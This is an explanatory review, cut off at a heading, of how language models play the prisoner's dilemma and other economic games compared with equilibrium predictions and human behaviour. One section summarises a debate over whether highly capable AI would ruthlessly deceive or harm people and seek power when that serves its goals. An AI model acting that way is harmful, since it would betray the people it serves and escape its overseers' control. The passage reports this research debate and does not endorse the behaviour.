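# Language models in economic and strategic games compared with game-theoretic predictions

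## The games, what theory predicts and how people play

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Researchers have tested its predictions in the laboratory since at least 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first small experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. Economists and psychologists have since had tens of thousands of people play games of this kind. In the last few years, researchers have also begun giving the games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The games are attractive for this purpose because researchers can compare a model's choices with both the calculated choices of a player who cared only about its own payoff and the recorded choices of people.

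Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma between 1.5% and 71.5%. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player takes the action that helps the others but lowers its own payoff. Whether either figure is surprising depends on the exact rules, especially what the players know about when the game ends. That knowledge can change the predicted level of cooperation from none to almost any amount.

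### The games and their solutions

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A common set of payoffs, and the one Affonso used, is 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 3, other 3 | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 by switching to defection.

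This result is the self-interested prediction, the equilibrium that follows if each player cares only about its own stated payoff. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that the numbers in such a table are material payoffs, and the researchers make no claim about how those relate to what a player values more broadly. For someone who also cares about fairness or how the other player fares, the effective payoffs are different, and cooperation may be the best choice. The next section discusses economists' formal models of such preferences and of plain error.

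The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among the players. With four players and a pot that doubles, each unit a player contributes returns only half a unit to that player, so theory predicts that self-interested players will contribute nothing, whatever the others do. If everyone contributed everything, they would all double their money. With two players who can contribute only all or nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

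In the dictator game one player divides a sum and the other takes what is left. Theory predicts that a self-interested divider will keep everything, because the recipient has no way to punish or reward the choice.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Nash equilibrium alone does not give a single prediction for this game. For example, if the responder plans to reject anything below half and the proposer offers exactly half, neither gains by changing its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it rests on a threat that the responder would have no reason to carry out, since rejecting an offer of one dollar out of ten means getting nothing instead of one dollar. Game theorists therefore use a stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats by requiring the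 players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward. They find it by backward induction, working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. In the ultimatum game, the responder accepts any positive amount, and the proposer, knowing this, offers next to nothing and keeps the rest.

The trust game can be solved the same way. A sender receives, say, $10 and can pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver chooses how much to return. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who expects this sends nothing, and the pair end up with $10 in total when they could have had $30.

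### Why the horizon matters

All of these games are one-shot if the players meet only once, with no later rounds in which to reward or punish each other. Many experiments repeat the prisoner's dilemma between the same two players, and the prediction then depends on whether the players know which round is the last.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known horizon, both players know which round is the last. Nothing follows round ten, so they play it as a one-shot dilemma and both defect. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, state the standard result that defecting in every round is the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium for any known number of rounds.

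With an indefinite horizon the players know only the chance of another round, usually written δ. There is now no last round from which to start the induction. Consider the strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until anyone defects and then defect for good. If both players follow it, each expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to

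δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop after each round, two players who care only about their own points can cooperate throughout, with neither having a reason to deviate. The threat to answer a defection with permanent defection is credible, because once both players are defecting for good, defecting is each one's best reply to the other. Cooperation under these conditions is therefore consistent with equilibrium and is weak evidence of generosity. Theory doesn't require cooperation, however, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that economists have long complained about this lack of a sharp prediction. Predicting play is even harder when a study's prompt simply leaves out the number of rounds, because the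 player has to guess δ and the experimenter does not know the guess.

Early cooperation in a game with a known horizon can also be consistent with self-interest. The unravelling argument assumes that each player is sure the other will follow it. In 1982 David Kreps and three co-authors showed that a little doubt on this point can make cooperation rational for a number of rounds. A measure that Embrey and colleagues use illustrates the size of the effect. In the ten-round game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a player considers only grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks the partner has adopted one of them. Grim trigger earns 30 against itself and 9 against a constant defector, while constant defection earns 14 and 10. The two plans break even when the chance that the partner plays grim trigger is 1 in 17, about 6%. (Neither plan is the best available, since a player with a cooperative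 partner does better by cooperating through round nine and defecting in round ten.) A self-interested player could therefore open with cooperation even when the partner is unlikely to cooperate. In round ten, defection earns more whatever the partner does, so last-round play is a much clearer test of whether a player departs from the self-interested prediction.

### What people do

People often cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, but the rate varies. Affonso cites a meta-analytic mean of about 37%. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma with more than 3,500 participants and found that rates vary with the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues tested this directly with eight payoff tables, across which cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% among British students, from 40% to 60% among online workers, and from 47% to 64% among other online workers who each played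 just one game. A larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection raised cooperation most dependably. Gächter and colleagues also re-analysed Mengel's data, keeping only games that met both standard conditions for a dilemma (the four payoffs in the right order, and mutual cooperation giving the highest joint total). In those games, this gain was the only payoff measure still associated with cooperation, and the association was weak.

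None of their payoff tables is exactly 5, 3, 1, 0. In the closest one, judged by the proportional gain from defecting, loss from being exploited and benefit of mutual cooperation, the cooperation rate was 38% among the students, 40% among the online workers who played all eight games and 53% among those who played once. For the payoffs that model experiments tend to use, roughly 40% to 50% is probably a fairer human baseline than the general mean of 37%.

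In public goods games, people contribute an average of 37.7% of their endowment, according to Affonso. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) summarises meta-analyses of the ultimatum game, in which proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average and most often offer half. Those offers are not purely generous, because human responders often reject low offers, so even a proposer who wanted only money would have to offer a fair amount. The dictator game removes the fear of rejection as a motive, so researchers like to run the two games together.

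According to Affonso's figures, senders in trust games pass on about 50% of their money and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. Senders therefore get back roughly $1.11 for each dollar sent, a small average gain. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends significantly on whether the experimenter pays everyone or only a random selection, and on whether the partner is a real person or a simulated one. *Cultures of Kindness*, their earlier working paper on 84 of these experiments, attributed about 40% of the variance in amounts sent to such procedures. This complicates comparisons between models and people, because a model's partner is very often simulated.

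Experience changes how people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five earlier experiments in which each game lasted a known number of rounds, from two to ten. In people's first game, last-round cooperation was between 10% and 37%, depending on the payoffs and the length. By the last game of the session it was between 0% and 27%, and mostly under 12%. In their own experiment, where participants played 20 or 30 such games against changing partners, last-round cooperation averaged 8.0% over the first fifteen games and 3.6% afterwards. First-round cooperation did not decline in the same way. In the condition most favourable to cooperation, with eight rounds and a mild temptation to defect, it rose from about 80% to 88%. People learned to cooperate until near the end and then defect, and with practice they began defecting earlier. This moved play towards the backward-induction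 prediction of defection in every round, but play was still far from that prediction after thirty games.

With an indefinite horizon, experienced people respond strongly to the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants and estimated first-round cooperation for one fixed set of payoffs:

| Chance of another round | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
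| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Newcomers play much the same way whether a game will almost certainly end or almost certainly continue. After fourteen games, their play differs between the two cases by about 60 percentage points. Repeated play therefore has two human baselines, one for newcomers and one for experienced players, and a model can look typical or odd depending on which one a study reports.

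### How a model plays

A language model plays by answering a text prompt. In Affonso's experiment, the prompt for the prisoner's dilemma contains the rules, the payoffs, the total number of rounds, both players' choices in every round so far, and a request for this round's choice. The prompt has to include the past choices because a model called afresh each round keeps no memory of earlier ones. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, assigned at random, so that the word "cooperate" does not influence the answer. A program reads the choice from the reply, calculates the payoffs and writes the next prompt. The other player may be a different model, a copy of the same model (self-play), or a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last choice. When the opponent follows a fixed rule, the experimenter can calculate the best reply to it.

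One-shot games need a single exchange. Araujo and Uhlig told six models that they had a sum to divide with a person or another AI model, explained what would happen if the other side accepted or refused, and asked for a proposal. Other prompts had the model advise a human proposer. The sums ran from $10 to $10,000. Each reply had to give a rationale, the amount to keep and the amount to hand over, and the researchers discarded replies whose amounts did not add up to the total. They ran each version of the prompt 50 times on each model, with a blank context each time.

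Researchers need to repeat each prompt because models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. But fifty replies from one model are more like one person's answers on fifty occasions, with no memory of the earlier ones, than like the answers of fifty people. They can show quite precisely how the model responds to that prompt without showing how it would respond to a slightly different one.

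Models also differ from human participants in that they earn no money. Participants in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues took home between $12.29 and $34.70, depending on how they played, but the $10 in a model's prompt is only text. Calling a model self-interested is therefore a convention, which treats the stated payoffs as what the player wants and predicts the choice that would maximise them.

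Models also differ from people in experience, so neither first-time nor experienced players are an exact baseline. A model that starts from a blank context has played no practice rounds, like a person in their first game. But its training data very likely included many discussions and analyses of the prisoner's dilemma, which a first-time volunteer has not read.

### How developers train the models

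That reading happens in the first of several stages of training, and later sections compare models from different stages. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model has been trained on a lot of writing about games, bargaining and fairness, but it only continues the text it receives. If a prompt describes a dilemma, the model may write another exam question instead of making a choice.

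Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the desired responses so that it learns to answer questions and follow instructions. Preference or reward training then makes the model more likely to give responses that people, a scoring model or an automatic check rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give responses that the second model scores highly. Raters tend to favour helpful and considerate replies, which is one reason to suspect that this stage affects how a model treats a partner in a game.

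Some models, called reasoning models, get more reward training, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, until they produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Araujo and Uhlig limited five of the six models they tested to 200 tokens per reply but allowed 2,000 for the sixth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, because it writes out its thinking at length. Companies that sell access to a model usually offer only the finished version, so researchers who want to compare training stages mostly have to use models whose developers have also published the intermediate versions.

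## Possible explanations for departures from equilibrium and how to tell them apart

A model that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma departs from the self-interested prediction, but this is not necessarily a mistake. Equilibrium calculations are based on utilities, which measure how much a player values each outcome overall. The points in the prompt may not capture everything the player values.

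Almost any choice is rational given some set of goals, so an explanation based on goals is testable only if it specifies them precisely enough to predict choices in other games. Economists have built several models that specify people's goals this precisely, along with models of how people make mistakes, and researchers can apply both kinds to language models.

### Caring about the other player's payoff

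Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, keep the assumption that players are rational and change only what some of them want. They suppose that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones behind. With two players,

utility = own payoff − a × (amount you are behind) − b × (amount you are ahead).

The weight a is at least as large as b, and b is at least 0 and below 1. A player with b = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over, because the gift costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two. With these preferences, your utilities in the dilemma become:

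| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | −5a |
| **You defect** | 5 − 5b | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting when 3 > 5 − 5b, or b > 0.4. Cooperating with a defector yields −5a, while defecting yields 1, so defection is always better. A player with b above 0.4 therefore cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. If both players have b above 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. If only one does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

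Cooperating at the same moment as a stranger therefore takes a lot of confidence. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperation is the better choice when

p(5b − 2) > (1 − p)(1 + 5a).

Fehr and Schmidt roughly estimate, from how people play the ultimatum game, that 40% of people have b = 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or 0. A player with b = 0.6 and a = 1 cooperates only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%. If at most 40% of partners would consider cooperating, nobody who knows this should cooperate. But on average, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot dilemmas. Those who do may be too optimistic about their partners, have other motives, or choose partly at random.

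If one player moves first, the second doesn't have to guess the first's move. A second mover who has seen the first cooperate compares 3 for cooperating with 5 − 5b for defecting. A self-interested first mover can also have a reason to cooperate. Cooperating earns it 3 if the second mover cooperates in return and 0 otherwise, while defecting earns it 1, so it should cooperate if the chance of cooperation in return is above one third. If 40% of partners would cooperate in return, cooperating earns 1.2 on average. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more than players who chose simultaneously. The second mover's choice is therefore better evidence of social preferences than the first mover's.

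Other social preferences also produce cooperation. For example, an altruistic player might add a fraction w of the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator it compares 3 + 3w with 5, and cooperates if w is above 2/3. Against a defector it compares 5w with 1 + w, and cooperates if w is above 1/4. This altruist cooperates more readily with a defector, because it gives up 1 point to give the defector 4, but would give up 2 points to give a cooperator 3. An opponent that always defects therefore separates this kind of altruism from inequity aversion. Reciprocity is harder to separate from inequity aversion, because a reciprocal player also stops cooperating with a defector. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why social preferences matter*, define reciprocity as responding to friendly or hostile acts even when no material gain can follow.

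Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences*, object that cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas is weak evidence for inequity aversion in particular, because other motives are almost always present too. With the payoffs here, switching from defection to cooperation against a cooperator removes a 5-point gap between the players but also raises their joint total from 5 to 6, so a player who cared only about the total would make the same switch.

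Fehr and Schmidt propose estimating each person's weights on being behind (a) and being ahead (b) from one game and testing them in others. In their model, a player gives half in the dictator game if b is above 0.5 and nothing if it is lower. A language model that gives half should therefore also return cooperation in the dilemma, which only needs b above 0.4. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it should reject any share below a/(1 + 2a), which is one third when a = 1. Many people give something between nothing and half in the dictator game, which the linear model doesn't predict, so Fehr and Schmidt suggest a curved penalty for being ahead. Even so, if a language model's implied weights vary widely from game to game, it doesn't have stable preferences of this kind, however often it cooperates.

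### Random error

Inequity aversion also does not explain some human play in public goods games. For groups of four, Fehr and Schmidt's estimates imply almost no contributions in the last period, but about a quarter of participants contributed something. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that randomness in choice, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey modelled in 1995, may account for much of the difference.

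In the usual logit version, players make costly errors less often than cheap ones:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^(λG)).

Here G is the expected gain from defecting and λ measures how sensitive the player is to that gain. In the dilemma, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so G = 1 + p, where p is again the chance that the other player cooperates. If both players have the same λ and correctly anticipate each other's errors, the cooperation rates are:

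| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation rate** | 50% | 43% | 34% | 23% | 10% |

Noise alone cannot raise the cooperation rate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma above 50%. Defection pays more whatever the other player does, so the gain from defecting, G, is always positive, and a player who responds to payoffs at all defects more often than not. A cooperation rate of 95% therefore needs another cause. A rate near 50% may mean only that the player is indifferent to the payoffs, and the ordinary human rate is low enough for noise alone to produce it.

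Researchers can check for noise by multiplying all the payoffs by ten. If λ stays the same, a player who cooperated 43% of the time should drop to 10%, while a completely indifferent player stays at 50%. Researchers can also run a control game in which the costly action helps nobody. A model that picks this action as often as it cooperates in the original game is probably making errors. Repeating each prompt shows whether the replies vary when the prompt is fixed. This matters because a 50% average across several prompts could come from a model that always cooperates on half of them and always defects on the others.

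The 50% limit applies only to random error. A model that confuses its own payoffs with the other player's, always picks the first option listed, or treats a one-shot game as a repeated one could cooperate every time. So a very high cooperation rate does not rule out weak strategic reasoning, and researchers need separate evidence that the model understands the game.

### Reputation

In repeated games, a self-interested player may cooperate now so that its partner keeps cooperating. In the 1982 model by Kreps and his co-authors, each player thinks the other might follow a cooperative rule such as tit-for-tat instead of maximising its own payoff. A self-interested player who defects early reveals that it is self-interested and loses the partner's cooperation, so it does better to act as if it follows the rule for a while.

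If a partner is about to cooperate but will answer any defection by defecting until the end, defecting now gains 2 points this round. Waiting one round to defect gains 4 points next round (5 rather than 1), provided the partner is still cooperating then. Waiting is therefore better if the partner is more than 50% likely to still be cooperating. This condition is easy to meet early in the game, since even a self-interested partner has reasons to keep cooperating. It is much harder to meet in round nine of ten, because the partner would have to cooperate in round ten against its own interest. In round ten, waiting gains nothing because no later round remains.

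The reputation model predicts high cooperation early on, a decline near the end and none in the last round. Affonso interprets the play of Google's Gemini 3 models this way because they cooperate for most of the game and stop cooperating in round ten. This interpretation is plausible, but a language model trained on analyses of repeated games might reproduce the pattern without strategic reasoning. Reputation also cannot explain cooperation in a one-shot game, unless the language model responds as if an observer might react later.

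### Imitation and recognition

A model trained on human text might play as people in that text do. This would explain cooperation rates close to human ones and offers of about half. It explains rates near 0% or 100% less well, but the text comes from many kinds of people, including textbook writers who prove that defection dominates and essayists who praise trust, and later training might favor one kind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pre-training on text, and that researchers believe later training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model an entirely new goal. If so, imitation and trained disposition are partly the same explanation, because pre-training supplies the personas and later training makes one of them dominant.

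The prisoner's dilemma is so widely discussed that a model may recognize it and repeat a familiar answer without responding to the payoffs. That answer could be to defect, from the textbook proof, or to cooperate, from the popular lesson that both players do better that way. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) argue that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" themselves trigger cooperation in the models they studied. To help test for recognition, researchers can use neutral labels and unfamiliar payoffs, or keep the famous wording but change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.

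### Playing against a copy

Some philosophers think that facing a copy of oneself, as a model does in self-play, changes what is rational. The argument goes back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called the idea superrationality and set players problems of this kind in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). According to the argument, two perfectly rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer. Either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so both should cooperate.

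Evidential decision theory can justify cooperation even when the players are not perfectly similar. It treats a player's choice as evidence about anything correlated with it, including the other player's choice, and recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3r, and defecting has r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, about 71%.

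Causal decision theorists reply that an action should be judged by what it causes, and your choice does not cause your copy's choice. Whatever the copy does, you get 1 or 2 more points by defecting. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), connects this to Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which you may take a closed box alone or also take an open box that holds a thousand dollars. The closed box contains a million if a predictor expected you to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is evidence that it holds the million, but its contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more. Lewis holds that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He considers defection rational, but acknowledges that this is controversial.

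Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis does not accept the full force of his own points. If an exact double is certain to do what you do, you can ensure that it cooperates by cooperating yourself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that it guarantees results as well as true causation does. The disagreement narrows when the problem is repeated. Schmidt-Petri argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* that the causal theorists are right about the one-shot case, but that taking one box is right when the problem repeats indefinitely, just as cooperation can be an equilibrium in an indefinitely repeated dilemma.

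The argument applies more directly to language models than to people, who rarely meet exact copies of themselves. Two copies of a model may still choose differently, because their answers are partly random and their prompts may differ. But if one decision set the same probability of cooperating, p, for both copies, and each then drew its choice independently, each copy's expected payoff would be 1 + 3p − p². This increases up to p = 1, so the best shared policy is still to cooperate every time.

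Unless the prompt reveals that the other player is a copy, a model can't be cooperating because it expects a copy to choose as it does. A prompt that mentions only "another player", like Affonso's, doesn't reveal this, even when the researchers are running self-play. A model that follows this reasoning should cooperate more when told it is playing a copy, including in the last round, and should defect against an opponent whose choice is unrelated to its own.

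### Three main explanations and what they predict

Most of the debate about language models concerns three broader explanations, each of which can involve several of the mechanisms above. The first is that training gives the model a stable tendency that does not depend on miscalculating its interests. The second is weak strategic reasoning, where the model fails to find the equilibrium or the best reply. The third is that departures will fade as models grow more capable. This is more a forecast than a separate cause, since departures could fade because reasoning improves or because training for success weakens cooperative tendencies.

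The table gives the simplest form of each for a model that cooperates more than the self-interested prediction.

| Test | Trained disposition | Weak strategic reasoning | Fades with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Last round, known horizon** | Cooperation continues even though the model can identify defection as the higher-paying choice | Cooperation continues and the model often gets the calculation wrong | Cooperation falls to zero in the most capable models |
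| **New labels, same payoffs** | Little change | Rates shift with the wording | Rates shift less in more capable models |
| **Longer reasoning** | Little change, with fairness among the stated reasons | Play moves towards the best reply | Play moves towards the self-interested prediction |
| **Training stages** | A clear change at the stage that instils the tendency | Departures shrink as training improves strategic skill | Cooperation falls as reward training on problem-solving increases |
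| **Newer models** | Depends on what each developer trains for | Departures shrink as strategic skill improves | Cooperation declines across developers |

No single row of the table is enough to identify the explanation. A trained tendency may depend on wording if training rewarded considerate answers mainly in conversations that sounded social. It would then disappear under neutral labels, much like a reasoning error. Longer reasoning may improve a model's calculations, but it also lets the model produce moral arguments. Comparisons between training stages are hard to interpret because the base model could already have a humanlike disposition. The most informative studies measure strategic competence separately, by asking the same model to identify the best reply or by giving it games in which self-interest and cooperation do not conflict.

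Affonso favours trained disposition as the explanation. He argues that the 25 models he tested all handle games of coordination and competition about equally well, but differ greatly in how much they cooperate, and that this depends more on the developer than on size or reasoning ability. This pattern counts against weak reasoning as the main cause of the differences in cooperation. It does not identify which part of training matters, because a developer's models share data and methods at every stage. Affonso also concedes that some models that cooperate in the last round may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

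Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that Brookins and DeBacker (2024) attributed GPT-4's humanlike cooperation to preference training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos themselves think models depart from equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma because they respond to particular words, not because they lack competence. But they found no general ability to play equilibria in unfamiliar games, so sensitivity to wording and lack of competence could both affect the same model. They also cite Jia and colleagues (2025), who evaluated 22 models and found that step-by-step reasoning helps but that neither reasoning nor scale guarantees play close to a Nash equilibrium. That result is consistent with weak reasoning as an explanation, and it is evidence against a simple version of the view that departures will disappear as models become more capable.

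### The wider dispute about capable AI

The idea that cooperation will fade is related to a disagreement about how ruthless highly capable AI will be. Some researchers reason from instrumental rationality (choosing whatever actions best achieve one's goals), while others give more weight to how existing models behave.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is likely to be ruthless. An AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences would need a way to find actions that succeed, and Byrnes thinks only consequentialism and imitation of skilled humans work in practice. A consequentialist AI searches for actions that produce particular outcomes. Byrnes argues that it will deceive or harm people whenever this helps, unless its designers prevent it, and he thinks nobody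 knows how to do that. For example, an AI trained to treat lying as bad would end up treating getting caught as bad. An AI that imitates humans is not ruthless by default, because most humans are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes the abilities of current language models almost entirely to imitation, but he expects superintelligence to need consequentialism, whether in modified language models or, more likely, in a different kind of system.

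Amodei criticises a related argument, that training on many varied tasks will inevitably teach AI to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks its proponents mistake a conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions for proof, and that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often such predictions fail. In particular, he rejects the assumption that a model must pursue a single narrow goal, and points to the humanlike personas that researchers find instead. He disputes that misaligned AI is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. But he still expects some of the strange behaviours of AI models to be coherent, persistent and destructive, and thinks a tendency to seek power could itself be part of a persona.

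Much of the disagreement is about what reward training does to a model that first learned by imitating people. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that developers increasingly use such training to build language models, and that it might produce goal-directed systems that keep humanlike goals. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models do research in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To keep good ideas and discard bad ones, they would have to select by results, and he thinks this selection would gradually dilute what they had learned from human text.

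Game experiments can test only part of this. Cooperation by language models is not evidence against Byrnes, because he expects systems that mostly imitate people not to be ruthless. If cooperation declined as the amount of reward training increased, that would support his concern, unless developers had deliberately trained the models to play more competitively. Cooperation that persisted after extensive reward training would fit Amodei's account better. But even consistent defection for points is weak evidence that a model would be ruthless elsewhere. People who bluff at poker are not usually dishonest in other settings, and a prompt that describes a game and a score implies that the model should play to win.

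## Cooperation in one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas

The first detailed studies of language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas seem to contradict each other. In one, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with opponents that sometimes defected. In another, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. Later studies used newer models and varied what the prompt revealed about when the game would end. That information often determines whether cooperation departs from equilibrium.

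### Forgiving and unforgiving models

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemma games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, ranging from 0 to 1 across games. They ran each game 100 times, and the prompt told the models to aim for the most points in the long run. They also quizzed the models on the payoffs and the history of the game. The models' accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%, so misunderstanding the rules probably explains little of how they played.

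Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated against an opponent program that defected in less than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the program always cooperated. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models cooperate at least as much as typical people. However, they take the human figures from earlier experiments, so the people and the models did not face the same opponents.

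Continuing to cooperate with a program that moves at random departs from the self-interested prediction, however many rounds are played, because the program's moves don't depend on the other player's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a program that cooperates 80% of the time earns 4.2 points a round by defecting and 2.4 by cooperating. Opening with cooperation makes sense because a model has no evidence at first that its opponent is random, but a hundred rounds provide enough.

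*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was unforgiving in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Llama 2 played ten-round games, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 10 points, mutual cooperators 8 each, mutual defectors 5 each and a lone cooperator 0. Against a program that defected in round one and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and defected in the other nine. This hardly changed when the researchers relabelled the options, reordered them or replaced points with dollars.

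GPT-4 earned 90 points this way and would have earned 72 by cooperating throughout. Game theory predicts constant defection in a ten-round game with a known end, so GPT-4's continued defection after its opponent defected was consistent with equilibrium. It departed from equilibrium when neither player defected first. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, including the last. GPT-4 also cooperated throughout with a program that always cooperates, earning 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100. Llama 2 cooperated in every round with every opponent and scored zero against a constant defector. Only Claude 2, which defected in 80% to 90% of rounds, came close to the prediction.

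When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds and so earned the maximum. It went back to cooperating after a defection when told that other players sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 could therefore find the more profitable play, at least when given a description of the opponent, and a single sentence in the prompt was enough to move it toward defection or cooperation.

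GPT-4's failures in a coordination game look more like weak strategic reasoning. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players get 10 and 7 points if both choose one option, 7 and 10 if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Giving way would have earned it 7 points instead of none in each of the other rounds, so neither selfishness nor generosity explains its choice. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the program's next move but did not act on the prediction. It coordinated better, with people as well as with the program, when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing.

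### The strategies of five later models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This covers situations that might not come up in a record of play. The prompt called the options L and R, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and described the game's length only as "several rounds". They asked each model each question 50 times, and the table gives the number of cooperative answers.

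| | First round | Both cooperated | Model cooperated, other defected | Model defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

These answers fully specify the strategy of a player that remembers only one round. GPT-4o's strategy is grim trigger, and Claude's is Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected.

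The plans also show how these models would treat the program that GPT-4 never forgave. After the program's one defection, all of them would defect in the next round, though Llama only sometimes, while the program cooperated. The fourth column shows what they would do after that. Claude and Llama would return to cooperation immediately, GPT-5 would do so about half the time, Gemini almost never and GPT-4o never. GPT-4's unforgiving play therefore persisted in GPT-4o but is not typical of later models.

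Cooperation under this prompt is consistent with equilibrium, because the models had to guess how long the game would last. Pal and colleagues calculate that all five plans are Nash equilibria if the game never ends. If it lasts 100 rounds on average, only the plans of GPT-4o and Llama remain equilibria.

### Ignoring the chance of another round

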